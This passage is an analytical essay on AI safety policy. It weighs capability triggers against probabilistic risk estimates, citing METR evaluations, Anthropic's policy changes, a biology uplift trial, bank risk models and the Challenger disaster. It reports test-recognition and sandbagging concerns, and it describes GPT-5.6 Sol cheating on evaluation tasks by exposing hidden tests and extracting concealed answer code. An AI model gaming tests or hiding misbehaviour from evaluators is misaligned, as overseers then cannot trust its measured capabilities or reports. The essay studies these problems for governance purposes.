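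In 2024, the argument that models might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, was mostly about future systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model has to be able to recognize a test before it can sandbag, and METR's report suggests that current models are at least close to having that ability, though it isn't evidence that Sol held back.

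A test after training also comes too late if a model could cause harm during training or while its developer uses it internally, so developers look for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear earlier. This works only if the precursors appear early enough to leave time to act. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single advance could produce a precursor and the dangerous ability at once.

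A defender of triggers can answer that failed elicitation also misleads risk estimators, who have to guess the number of attackers as well. That is a good but partial answer, because a risk estimate, unlike a pass-or-fail result, can show the doubt as a wider range.

### Passing a test and crossing a threshold

Defenders who say that outsiders can check a capability may mean that outsiders can check a score. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, applies a distinction from the social sciences to the first version of Anthropic's policy. A measurement is *reliable* if different people who make it get the same result, and *valid* if it captures what they meant to measure. A multiple-choice virology exam could be reliable and still be a poor guide to who can grow a virus. Kasirzadeh regards the policy as a measurement of catastrophic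 risk, which nobody can observe, through observable things such as test scores.

The capability threshold itself cannot be observed directly either. Anthropic's weapons threshold, for instance, depends on whether a model can significantly help novices. To judge that from an exam score, an evaluator has to infer laboratory performance from written answers, a novice's results from the model's, and success at building a whole weapon from success at a few of the steps. The evaluator also has to decide how much help is significant. Outsiders can repeat the exam but can only agree or disagree with the inferences, which is one reason Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to state and justify their assumptions.

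After more than two years of using pre-set capability levels, Anthropic said in the post announcing its February 2026 policy rewrite that they were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

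Anthropic wrote this while explaining why it was loosening its commitments, so it had some reason to stress how hard the old ones were to apply. But the best public evidence from a laboratory supports the same conclusion.

### What 153 novices could show

That evidence comes from Active Site's randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters had failed to predict its result. The novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was a sequence of three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The novices with AI could use the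 leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, that range runs from about five percentage points lower to about eleven points higher.

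The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its main result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

The researchers also combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model, which suggested that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also reached more of the intermediate stages, 21 of the 22 tracked, and did better at growing cells, 69% against 55%, though that difference was just short of statistical significance. These findings suggest modest help, but they deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the combined analysis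 after seeing the results.

The novices may also not have got the most out of the models. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which beginners were unlikely to notice, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since better tools and more practiced users could do more. But the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the steps separately, so it didn't show that anyone could complete a whole project.

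A developer asked whether the models of mid-2025 "significantly help" novices could cite the main result and answer no, cite the combined analysis and answer perhaps, or cite the upper end of the interval and answer that it cannot tell. Even perfect data would not settle the question unless someone had first said how large an increase counts as significant. People who set that threshold afterwards may be under pressure to choose a convenient one.

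No trial of this kind could feasibly detect a smaller effect. To have a 90% chance of detecting the one-point uplift in the earlier invented example, say a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%, researchers would need about 11,000 people in each group. Uplift trials thus face a problem similar to that of estimating the probability of rare events, although they require thousands of volunteers rather than thousands of years of observation.

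The trial still supports premise 2 in one respect. The researchers registered their plan in advance, an outside statistician assigned people to the two groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Another laboratory could repeat the trial. It also showed within months that the forecasters were wrong about novices. Nobody can test their estimate for an epidemic in the same way.

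### Three time horizons for one model

Tests that involve no novices should be easier to interpret, and METR's are among the best known. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the result was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, which is imprecise but usable.

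In June 2026 it tried the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. The result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored these attempts. The last column below shows whether each result would have set off a capability trigger with an invented threshold, a time horizon of 100 hours.

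| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Has Sol crossed 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Impossible to say |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – | Yes |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Each way of counting cheating has some merit. Someone who wants to know whether Sol can do honest engineering work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking might see the cheating as stronger evidence of capability than the work.

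METR, an outside evaluator, considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be correct, but METR's own test could not answer the question. METR instead relied on judgment, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

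OpenAI also set the terms of access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood this approval as a check for confidential material, and that METR did not change any conclusions because of the review. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it asks readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. An outsider who needs the developer's permission to check a capability is in a weaker position than premise 2 suggests.

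METR found Sol's misbehavior somewhat reassuring because it was so open. If OpenAI could catch the model cheating and trying to conceal it, the company would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators cannot tell whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehavior by testing it before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

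### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

Developers have responded to this ambiguity by changing what sets off the trigger. A plain trigger applies when the evidence shows that the model has reached the capability threshold. A "cannot rule out" trigger applies when the evidence fails to show that the model is below it. The two differ only when the evidence fits a model on either side of the threshold, which is Anthropic's zone of ambiguity. Anthropic was in that zone in May 2025, when it activated its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution although it couldn't establish that its model had crossed the threshold.

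In August 2026, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, and a few weeks later it declared that Astra had. The first statement was about the limits of OpenAI's evidence, so an outsider can assess it only by asking whether OpenAI tested thoroughly enough. The second was about the model itself, so if Astra has the hacking abilities that OpenAI describes, a few documented cases would show it, and an expert with access to the model could look for more.

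The "cannot rule out" rule has the advantage that developers can't avoid safeguards by testing carelessly. Careless testing finds nothing, so it doesn't set off a plain trigger, but it leaves U high, which makes the safeguards compulsory under the "cannot rule out" rule. Kasirzadeh recommends a similar rule for the higher safety levels, based on the precautionary principle that whoever proposes a possibly dangerous step should have to show that it is safe.

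Taken literally, though, the rule would apply to every model if Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests never establish an upper bound, because U would always be above T. In practice a developer stops testing when it considers the remaining possibility remote enough, which is a judgment about probability. The defenders of triggers wanted to avoid probabilities, but the rule still depends on a probability about the model's abilities instead of the harm.

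The probability that a developer has wrongly ruled out an ability is easier to check, because the answer can come out within months. Better tools showed what GPT-4 Turbo could do without anyone having to wait for an attack. An outside body could record the abilities that each developer had ruled out and count how many later turned up in the same model. If one in ten did, everyone would know roughly how reliable a developer's assurance was. Littlewood and Strigini later advised stating a claim together with one's confidence in it and treating both as open to evidence, which fits well here.

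Such a trigger does less to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for that. A company can impose safeguards on itself because it isn't sure, but it is hard to convince a rival to do the same for that reason.

Once the safeguards are running, outsiders can check them by trying to get past the filters. Anthropic's rewards for people who find ways through have drawn hundreds of participants. Such tests can estimate small probabilities of failure per attempt, because making 30,000 attempts is feasible, while observing a system for 30,000 years is not. The UK's nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s similarly limited what engineers could claim about software. Engineers could never assume that a safety-critical program would fail less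 than once in 10,000 demands, and separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. A developer could likewise claim no more for its filters than its tests support, provided the test attacks resemble real ones.

How much easier a capability is to check than a probability also depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a model can do the whole task inside a computer, and one successful break-in shows that it can. In biology, a proper check requires people, laboratories and months of work. For loss of control, evaluators have to test a system that may be able to recognize the test and may have reasons to fail it. Risk estimates get weaker in the same order. They are soundest for cybercrime and have nothing to start from for loss of control, where a capability trigger is also hardest to check.

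## Whether triggers resist motivated estimation

When forecasters disagree 200-fold about an epidemic, or evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, they still have to report something, and what they report may depend on what they stand to gain. According to Premise 3, a developer has less room for motivated estimation when it reports what a model can do than when it reports how likely a catastrophe is.

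People shade an estimate only when they have both discretion and a stake in the answer. An estimator has discretion when she can choose among several defensible assumptions, and a stake when some answers would be worse for her than others. A shopkeeper may have a strong reason to overstate the money in his till, but he has little discretion because anyone can recount it. A weather forecaster makes many judgment calls but seldom gains anything by promising sun. A company that estimates the risk of its own product has a lot of discretion and a lot at stake.

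### Five small changes

The earlier formula for the added yearly risk of a biological attack has four factors. An analyst would probably split one of them, the number of serious attempts, into the number of people who could try and the share who do, so she would have five factors to judge. All the figures below are invented.

| Factor | First estimate | Second estimate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
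| People with the means to try in a given year | 2,000 | 1,000 | Many of them have no laboratory |
| Share who make a serious attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Most plots end at the planning stage |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 10% | 5% | Engineers have just fixed the worst gap in the filters |
| Uplift | 2 points | 1 point | Written tests flatter the model |
| Chance that defenses fail | 50% | 25% | DNA sellers are about to screen orders more strictly |
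| **Added yearly risk** | **0.2%** | **0.006%** | |

The first total is twenty times the illustrative limit of 0.01 percentage points, and the second is below it. Each change only halves a number, but five halvings divide the product by 32. A reviewer checking the table line by line would struggle to call any of the reasons wrong, since experts often disagree about such quantities by much more than a factor of two.

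Even an honest analyst may look harder for mistakes when the total would stop the release than when it would allow it. Her wish for a low total then pushes all five errors in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

A capability trigger depends only on uplift, so a developer who halved the uplift estimate could keep a model below the threshold only if its true uplift were less than twice the threshold. Shading the full risk estimate could bring a model under the limit even if it were up to 32 times over. This illustrates premise 3, which holds as long as measuring uplift involves only one judgment. It often involves several, as with METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and the trial with 153 novices. A trigger is harder to bias than a risk estimate only to the extent that it leaves the developer fewer choices.

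### Banks that rate their own loans

Banks provide the best evidence of how much people shade estimates in practice, because their estimates of default risk affect how much *capital* they need and can be checked against later defaults. Capital is the owners' money that regulators require a bank to use for part of its lending, so that the owners absorb losses first, and banks generally prefer to need less of it. An international agreement known as Basel I fixed the amount for broad classes of loans. In 2007 its successor, Basel II, let banks with approved models estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year, and required less capital for loans to borrowers with lower estimates.

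Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank estimated default probabilities for all these corporate loans, but only some of the estimates affected its capital. Some firms also borrowed from two such banks at once. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but only one bank's estimate had begun to affect its capital.

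For the same firm in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22 to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital requirement. Across all the loans, the estimate averaged 1.8% when it determined capital and 2.6% when it did not, yet the loans with the lower estimates defaulted slightly more often. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on them, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9% on the other loans. Behn and colleagues think this suggests the banks knew these loans were riskier than they had reported.

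The order in which supervisors approved the models doesn't explain the gap. They approved the better models first, which should have improved the accuracy of the estimates that counted. The financial crisis doesn't explain the gap either, since it remained in 2012, after the economy had recovered.

Banks that were short of capital reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same firm. The gap was largest for the safest firms, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, and it was much larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. It was smaller for the few firms that an outside agency had also rated, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's rating.

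Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing fraud. Supervisors approved every model, although a bank could have more than a hundred of them, with thousands of parameters. Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when banks moved the loans to the new system. The difference appeared in new loans. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults on loans from the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more than on loans from the year before. The economists compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less accurate once people have a reason to aim for a particular value.

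Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in loans that several banks had made jointly, for which each bank had to report its own risk estimate to US regulators. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. Across a portfolio, the difference in the estimated probability of default was as large as one percentage point. It was concentrated in loans to privately held firms, where banks have more discretion because outsiders know less about the borrower. But differences between banks don't prove a motive. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks disagreed substantially about the same loans, but that only a few set default probabilities systematically higher or lower.

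Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading, and regulators can check these estimates within months. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 days a quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Banks exceeded their reported loss on an average of 0.54 days a quarter, close to what accurate reports would produce. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its reported loss on 1.17 more days in the following quarter. Capital should make no difference, since the one-in-a-hundred standard is the same for every bank. The relationship was strongest when the whole financial system was in trouble, which is when regulators most need accurate reports.

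Regulators put a bank in a stricter category once its losses have exceeded its reported figure on five days in a year. This brings more scrutiny and can bring a higher capital requirement. In the next quarter, losses at banks just over this line exceeded the reported figures almost five times as often as losses at banks just under it. Begley and colleagues' explanation is that a bank just under the line has an incentive to stay there, while a bank just over it has already faced many of the consequences of crossing.

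This is partly encouraging for capability triggers. The line seems to have kept banks just under it careful, because regulators counted days of losses, which a bank can't reinterpret. But those who have already crossed a line have less reason to be careful. An AI developer whose model has passed the highest threshold in its policy would be in the same position, unless further findings had further consequences.

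The banks shaded their estimates by much less than in the 32-fold example. But supervisors examined their models, and defaults among thousands of borrowers soon showed how accurate the estimates had been. A developer estimating the probability of an engineered pandemic has no comparable record to check its estimate against. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favor simpler bank rules such as the leverage ratio, which ignores how risky each loan is.

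### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

The gap was much larger for the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the January 1986 *Challenger* disaster, compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one, and he asked what had caused their "fantastic faith in the machinery".

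An analyst could produce a thousandfold gap by cutting each of five factors to about a quarter of its value. Feynman's comparison doesn't show that the managers got their figure that way, or that they didn't believe it. But the people who had to defend the launch schedule gave the far lower estimate.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used 30 years of flight experience and an up-to-date risk model to estimate the danger at milestones from the first launch onward. According to a news report posted on collectSPACE, NASA's safety office put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with *Challenger*'s last flight. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 missions without a loss. Either it was lucky or the later figures are somewhat too high. Even going by the record of one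 loss in 25 flights, the managers' estimate was 4,000 times too low and the engineers' four times too low. The engineers were also too optimistic, so removing the motive would have made the estimate much less wrong but still not accurate.

Defenders of triggers can cite the Shuttle as a warning against letting an interested party state a probability, but the case also supports using risk estimates. Feynman could work out the 300 years only because the managers had stated a number. If they had merely called the Shuttle safe enough to fly, he would have had no figure to test against the flight record. A developer does roughly the same when it reports only that a model is below a threshold.

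An organization can also avoid an unwelcome number by not producing it. During the Apollo program, a risk analysis put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator thought such numbers could do irreparable harm, and NASA stopped producing them. It was still avoiding them when it made decisions that increased the Shuttle's danger.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* concludes from the accident that engineers should use probabilistic risk assessment more when they design a system, and that some launch criteria should be impossible to waive. Managers launched despite record low temperatures and ice on the launch pad, so the accident is also evidence that rules fail when the people under pressure to launch can set them aside.

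### Pressure at Anthropic

Anthropic has used capability triggers long enough for someone involved to describe how they affect the people who apply them. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of policies based on these triggers in 2023 and, according to GovAI, led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He has since explained what he thought was wrong with the old version.

Anthropic's next thresholds, for weapons and for automated AI research, implied that it would have to protect its models against theft by state-backed programs. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would have the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it so much that the effect would be similar. He expected a pause by one company to hurt that company badly and do the public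 little good, because others would carry on. He therefore felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

Karnofsky was defending a change that he had advocated for about a year, so he had some reason to stress the old policy's faults. GovAI describes the same incentive, but as one of Anthropic's own justifications for the rewrite, so it isn't independent evidence. Still, his account is more credible because it is uncomfortable for a company to have in public and fits what economists found at banks. His assurance that no call was unreasonable offers limited reassurance, because every step in the 32-fold example was reasonable too.

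His testimony weakens premise 3 because it is about stakes, whereas the usual argument for triggers is about discretion. A trigger may leave a developer fewer judgments to shade than a risk estimate would, but if one of those judgments can halt the company's main business, the temptation to shade it is very strong. A risk threshold that halted development would create the same temptation. The testimony is evidence against making a pause depend on any finding the company makes about itself, whether about capability or probability.

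The pressure was partly a sign that the rule was working, since a commitment nobody is ever tempted to break doesn't constrain anyone. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to make its filters against weapons requests much harder to get around than they would otherwise have been. But he attributes that success to a goal that was ambitious and, as it turned out, achievable. Anthropic put those safeguards in place as a precaution, so it was willing to act against its short-term interest when that meant building filters and improving security. Nobody knows whether it would have been equally willing to pause, because it removed the implied commitment to pause before it had to make that decision.

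Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the version of its policy dated 24 February 2026. The old policy had an escape clause that would have let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. According to GovAI, if Anthropic had kept the commitment and used the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the risk, even if it added a lot. The clause would therefore have moved the bias from estimates of what a model can do to estimates of how much difference it makes, which are probably easier to bias. GovAI concludes that it was better to drop the commitment openly. It also warns that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more scrutiny than publishing a Risk Report in which the company admits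 a high risk and justifies going ahead.

Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest, since their writers no longer face drastic consequences for reaching certain conclusions. That is plausible, although a report of high risk would still worry customers and regulators. The drawback is that even an honest finding of high risk no longer requires anyone to stop.

A later event fits Karnofsky's account. In November, Anthropic declared that the higher of the old policy's two thresholds for automated AI research had been met. According to GovAI, the February rewrite kept only that threshold. Under the old policy, crossing it implied the protections that he thought unachievable. Under the February version, crossing it commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap, which the company says are not hard commitments.

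One case can't show what the company would have declared under the old rule, and its models had improved in the meantime. The announcement also came in an amendment to its share prospectus. A company selling shares has legal reasons not to hide a risk, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. Motivated estimation can make a company too quick, as well as too slow, to conclude that a threshold has been crossed.

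### Setting a threshold, judging it and rewriting it

Bias can affect a capability trigger when a company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, or rewrites the rule, and each of these stages needs a different safeguard.

A company that sets a threshold well before it trains the model can't be sure which answer it will later want. This protection weakens as the model gets closer, because a company that can predict its next model's abilities can set the threshold just above them. Vague wording such as "significantly" also undoes the protection, because the company then sets part of the threshold after seeing the results. It could instead publish, before testing, which tests it will run, how hard the testers will work on elicitation, how they will count cheating, and what result means that the model has crossed the threshold. Active Site's researchers took a similar precaution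 with their laboratory trial.

Fixing these choices has a drawback. A company bound by METR's usual rule for cheating would have had to report Sol as below the hypothetical threshold of 100 hours, a result that METR distrusted. A sensible compromise is to let evaluators depart from the plan only to be more cautious, though developers would then have to respond to some false alarms.

At this stage a risk threshold is no easier to bend than a capability threshold, and "0.01%" leaves less to interpret than "significantly".

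Outside testers help most in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, if they don't depend on the developer as METR depended on OpenAI. Under Anthropic's February policy, GovAI reports, an independent party has to review a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has redacted the report heavily. Karnofsky says the company wants reviews sooner but has trouble finding impartial reviewers. Many of its employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the work. He also thinks a company could do little about an unfair reviewer, since it couldn't argue its case in public without disclosing secrets. The bank studies suggest that these difficulties are worth overcoming. Behn and colleagues' review reports that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits the banks' discretion.

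Several testers could also examine the same model, just as banks that share a loan each estimate the same borrower's risk. Regulators could then see which tester's results regularly differed from the others'. But Plosser and Santos warn that once banks know regulators will compare their estimates, they may report what they expect the others to report. Testers should therefore submit their results before they see anyone else's.

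Outsiders can also make risk estimates, but there the choice of outsiders matters a great deal. One remedy is to take most of the factors out of the developer's hands. Suppose a public body decided, for a year at a time, how many attempts to assume, what share of them get past the safeguards and how often defenses fail. With the first estimates in the table, these factors come to 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. A model would then stay within the limit of 0.0001 exactly when its uplift was at most

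0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

or a tenth of a percentage point. The developer would have to judge one factor, as under a capability trigger, and would have no more room to shade it. So most of the advantage that premise 3 claims for triggers comes from fixing the other factors in advance, and a risk threshold can have that advantage too. The example also shows a drawback. To detect an uplift of a tenth of a point, a trial would need about a million novices in each group, so the developer's one remaining judgment would still be mostly guesswork.

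Even with the same protections, a wrong answer is more likely to be exposed under a trigger than under an estimate. Regulators could count a bank's bad days within a quarter. If a developer denies that its model can do something, a researcher with better tools may show within months that it can, as Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo. But if a developer shaded its estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.006%, nobody could catch it nearly that quickly. Fear of exposure should therefore discourage shading more under a trigger than under an estimate, especially when the trigger concerns hacking.

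Under either kind of rule, a company has less reason to skew a result if the consequences are bearable. The Basel banking rules, for example, raise the penalty for inaccurate estimates of trading losses in steps. Regulators multiply a bank's reported figure by three if its losses exceeded that figure on four or fewer days in the past year, and the multiplier rises to four if they did so on ten or more. A developer could likewise add safeguards gradually as evidence of a capability builds up, so that no single finding decides whether it may continue its work.

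For some dangers, though, adequate safeguards may be too burdensome for a company acting alone. Karnofsky thinks this is true of protecting models from the most capable governments. If a policy demands such safeguards, the company has a reason to understate the danger, and if it doesn't, the danger remains. The solution is for someone who doesn't bear the burden to make the judgment and impose it on competitors too. Karnofsky doubts that governments will do this soon, but he agrees that they can't leave the matter to the companies.

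A company that gets an unwelcome result can also change the rule rather than the finding. AI developers can do this because they write their own policies, whereas banks can't rewrite the Basel rules. Anthropic's rewrite removed the lower research threshold, which covered models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It also removed a promise to make an affirmative case that the company had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Radiological and nuclear weapons were dropped from the policy too, and GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't explain why.

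Karnofsky replies that the revision took a year of work, so nobody can change the policy on a whim, and that it was better to change it early, on principle, than at the last moment, when a model was about to cross a threshold. The second point has some force, because the same reasoning supports setting thresholds before the results come in. But Anthropic's leaders already thought their models might well reach the thresholds within two years, so they could guess which version would suit them. Under a stricter rule, any loosening would apply only to models the company has not begun to train, and an outside body would have to approve it.

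Such a rule would work just as well for a risk threshold. A company can raise a maximum acceptable probability as easily as it can redefine an ability, but a change from 0.01% to 0.1% would be harder to present as a clarification.

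## Choosing a policy without probabilities

Even an honest developer has to decide what to do about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and has to do so without knowing how many people would try. According to premise 4, a capability trigger does acceptably well whether many people would try or only a few. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing a policy when the probabilities are unknown, and some favor the trigger much less than others.

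### Three policies and three rules

Suppose the developer can never add safeguards, always add them, or follow a capability trigger and add them only if tests find the dangerous ability. These figures are invented and measure loss to society in arbitrary units. Safeguards add a loss of 30, and testing adds 2. A dangerous ability adds 100 without safeguards and 10 with them.

| Policy | Cost in A: no dangerous ability | Cost in B: tests find the ability | Cost in C: tests miss the ability | Largest regret over A and B | Largest regret over A, B and C |
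|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never safeguard | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Always safeguard | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Capability trigger | 2 | 42 | 102 | 2 | 62 |

Start with futures A and B, which means assuming that the tests never miss anything.

*Maximin* chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced it in the 1940s, as Sniedovich recounts in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. The worst cost is 100 without safeguards, 40 with permanent safeguards and 42 under the trigger, so maximin favors permanent safeguards. Other figures would still rank permanent safeguards above the trigger, because a trigger that works leads to the same safeguards in the dangerous future and adds the cost of the tests. Maximin can be wasteful. If safeguards cost 89, the worst case would be 99 with them and 100 without, so a developer following maximin would spend 89 on a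 model that might be harmless to save one unit if it turned out to be dangerous.

The *minimax regret* rule, usually credited to Leonard Savage, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest policy in that future. The lowest cost is 0 in A and 40 in B. Permanent safeguards have a regret of 30 in A, and going without safeguards has a regret of 60 in B. The trigger has a regret of only 2 in either future, so the rule selects it by a wide margin.

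*Robust satisficing* means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as an alternative to maximizing expected value. If any cost up to 50 is good enough, permanent safeguards and the trigger both qualify in A and in B. The developer can then choose between them on other grounds, such as the 28 units that the trigger saves when the model is harmless.

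### Which futures to include

In future C, the model has the ability but the tests miss it. The trigger then costs 102, because society pays for the tests and still suffers the full harm. Including C raises the trigger's largest regret from 2 to 62, the highest of the three policies. Permanent safeguards now have the lowest, at 30, and are the only policy that costs no more than 50 in every future. Calling the trigger robust on the basis of A and B alone assumes that the tests work, and GPT-4 Turbo's results with better tools are a good reason not to assume that.

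Premise 4 is mainly about the number of attackers, which the table leaves out because it counts the full harm whenever a dangerous ability has no safeguards. In a future where the tests find the ability but nobody ever tries to use it, going without safeguards costs nothing, permanent safeguards cost 30 and the trigger costs 32. Once this future is included, the trigger's largest regret is 32 even if the tests never miss, slightly more than the 30 for permanent safeguards. Both figures are low enough that premise 4 is right that a trigger does acceptably well however many attackers there are, provided its tests work. But permanent safeguards do just as well, and the trigger's advantage over them is that it costs so little when the model is harmless.

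Adding futures to the list can even favor never adding safeguards. Suppose the model is harmless, but its filters keep biologists from containing a natural epidemic, which adds a cost of 100. Permanent safeguards then cost 130, the trigger costs 2 and never adding safeguards costs 0. When this future is added to A, B and C, the largest regret is 130 for permanent safeguards, 62 for the trigger and 60 for never adding safeguards. Each of the three policies is therefore best for some list of futures, so a developer that drew up its list after seeing the costs could justify any of them.

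### Searching for failures

*Robust decision making*, a method that researchers at RAND developed around 2000, reduces this problem by making the list very long and having a computer look for the futures in which a policy fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. It has four main steps:

1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on their goals, the candidate policies and the factors they are unsure about.
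2. They run each policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors, without first deciding which combinations are likely.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, or propose a new one, and run the analysis again.

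An early application concerned climate policy. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes how David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. Their model simulated a varied population making decisions about energy. They knew some inputs well, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization, but could give only a range for others. There were far too many combinations of input values to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in each future. They found that the tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if either the new technologies got cheaper as they spread or their users learned from them.

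The revision step is often what makes the method worth using. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a short article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood walls, where a first round of analysis may suggest designs that nobody had considered.

An AI developer could stress-test a capability trigger in the same way by varying the number of attackers, the uplift, the share of attempts that get past the filters and the chance that the tests miss an ability. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks might be useful even though their numbers are rough, because robust decision making only needs a model to work out what follows from each set of assumptions. The developer would soon find that the trigger fails when tests miss an ability, and probably also when the tests don't give enough warning to build safeguards in time. The developer might respond by putting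 basic filters on every model or adopting the "cannot rule out" rule.

But a computer can only combine factors that somebody has put into the model. For loss of control, where experts disagree about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, thousands of simulated futures might all leave out the one that happens. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the idea that a policy which does well across the futures we know about is also more likely to avoid disaster in those we haven't thought of, but they aren't sure whether they would endorse it.

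### Whether probabilities come back in

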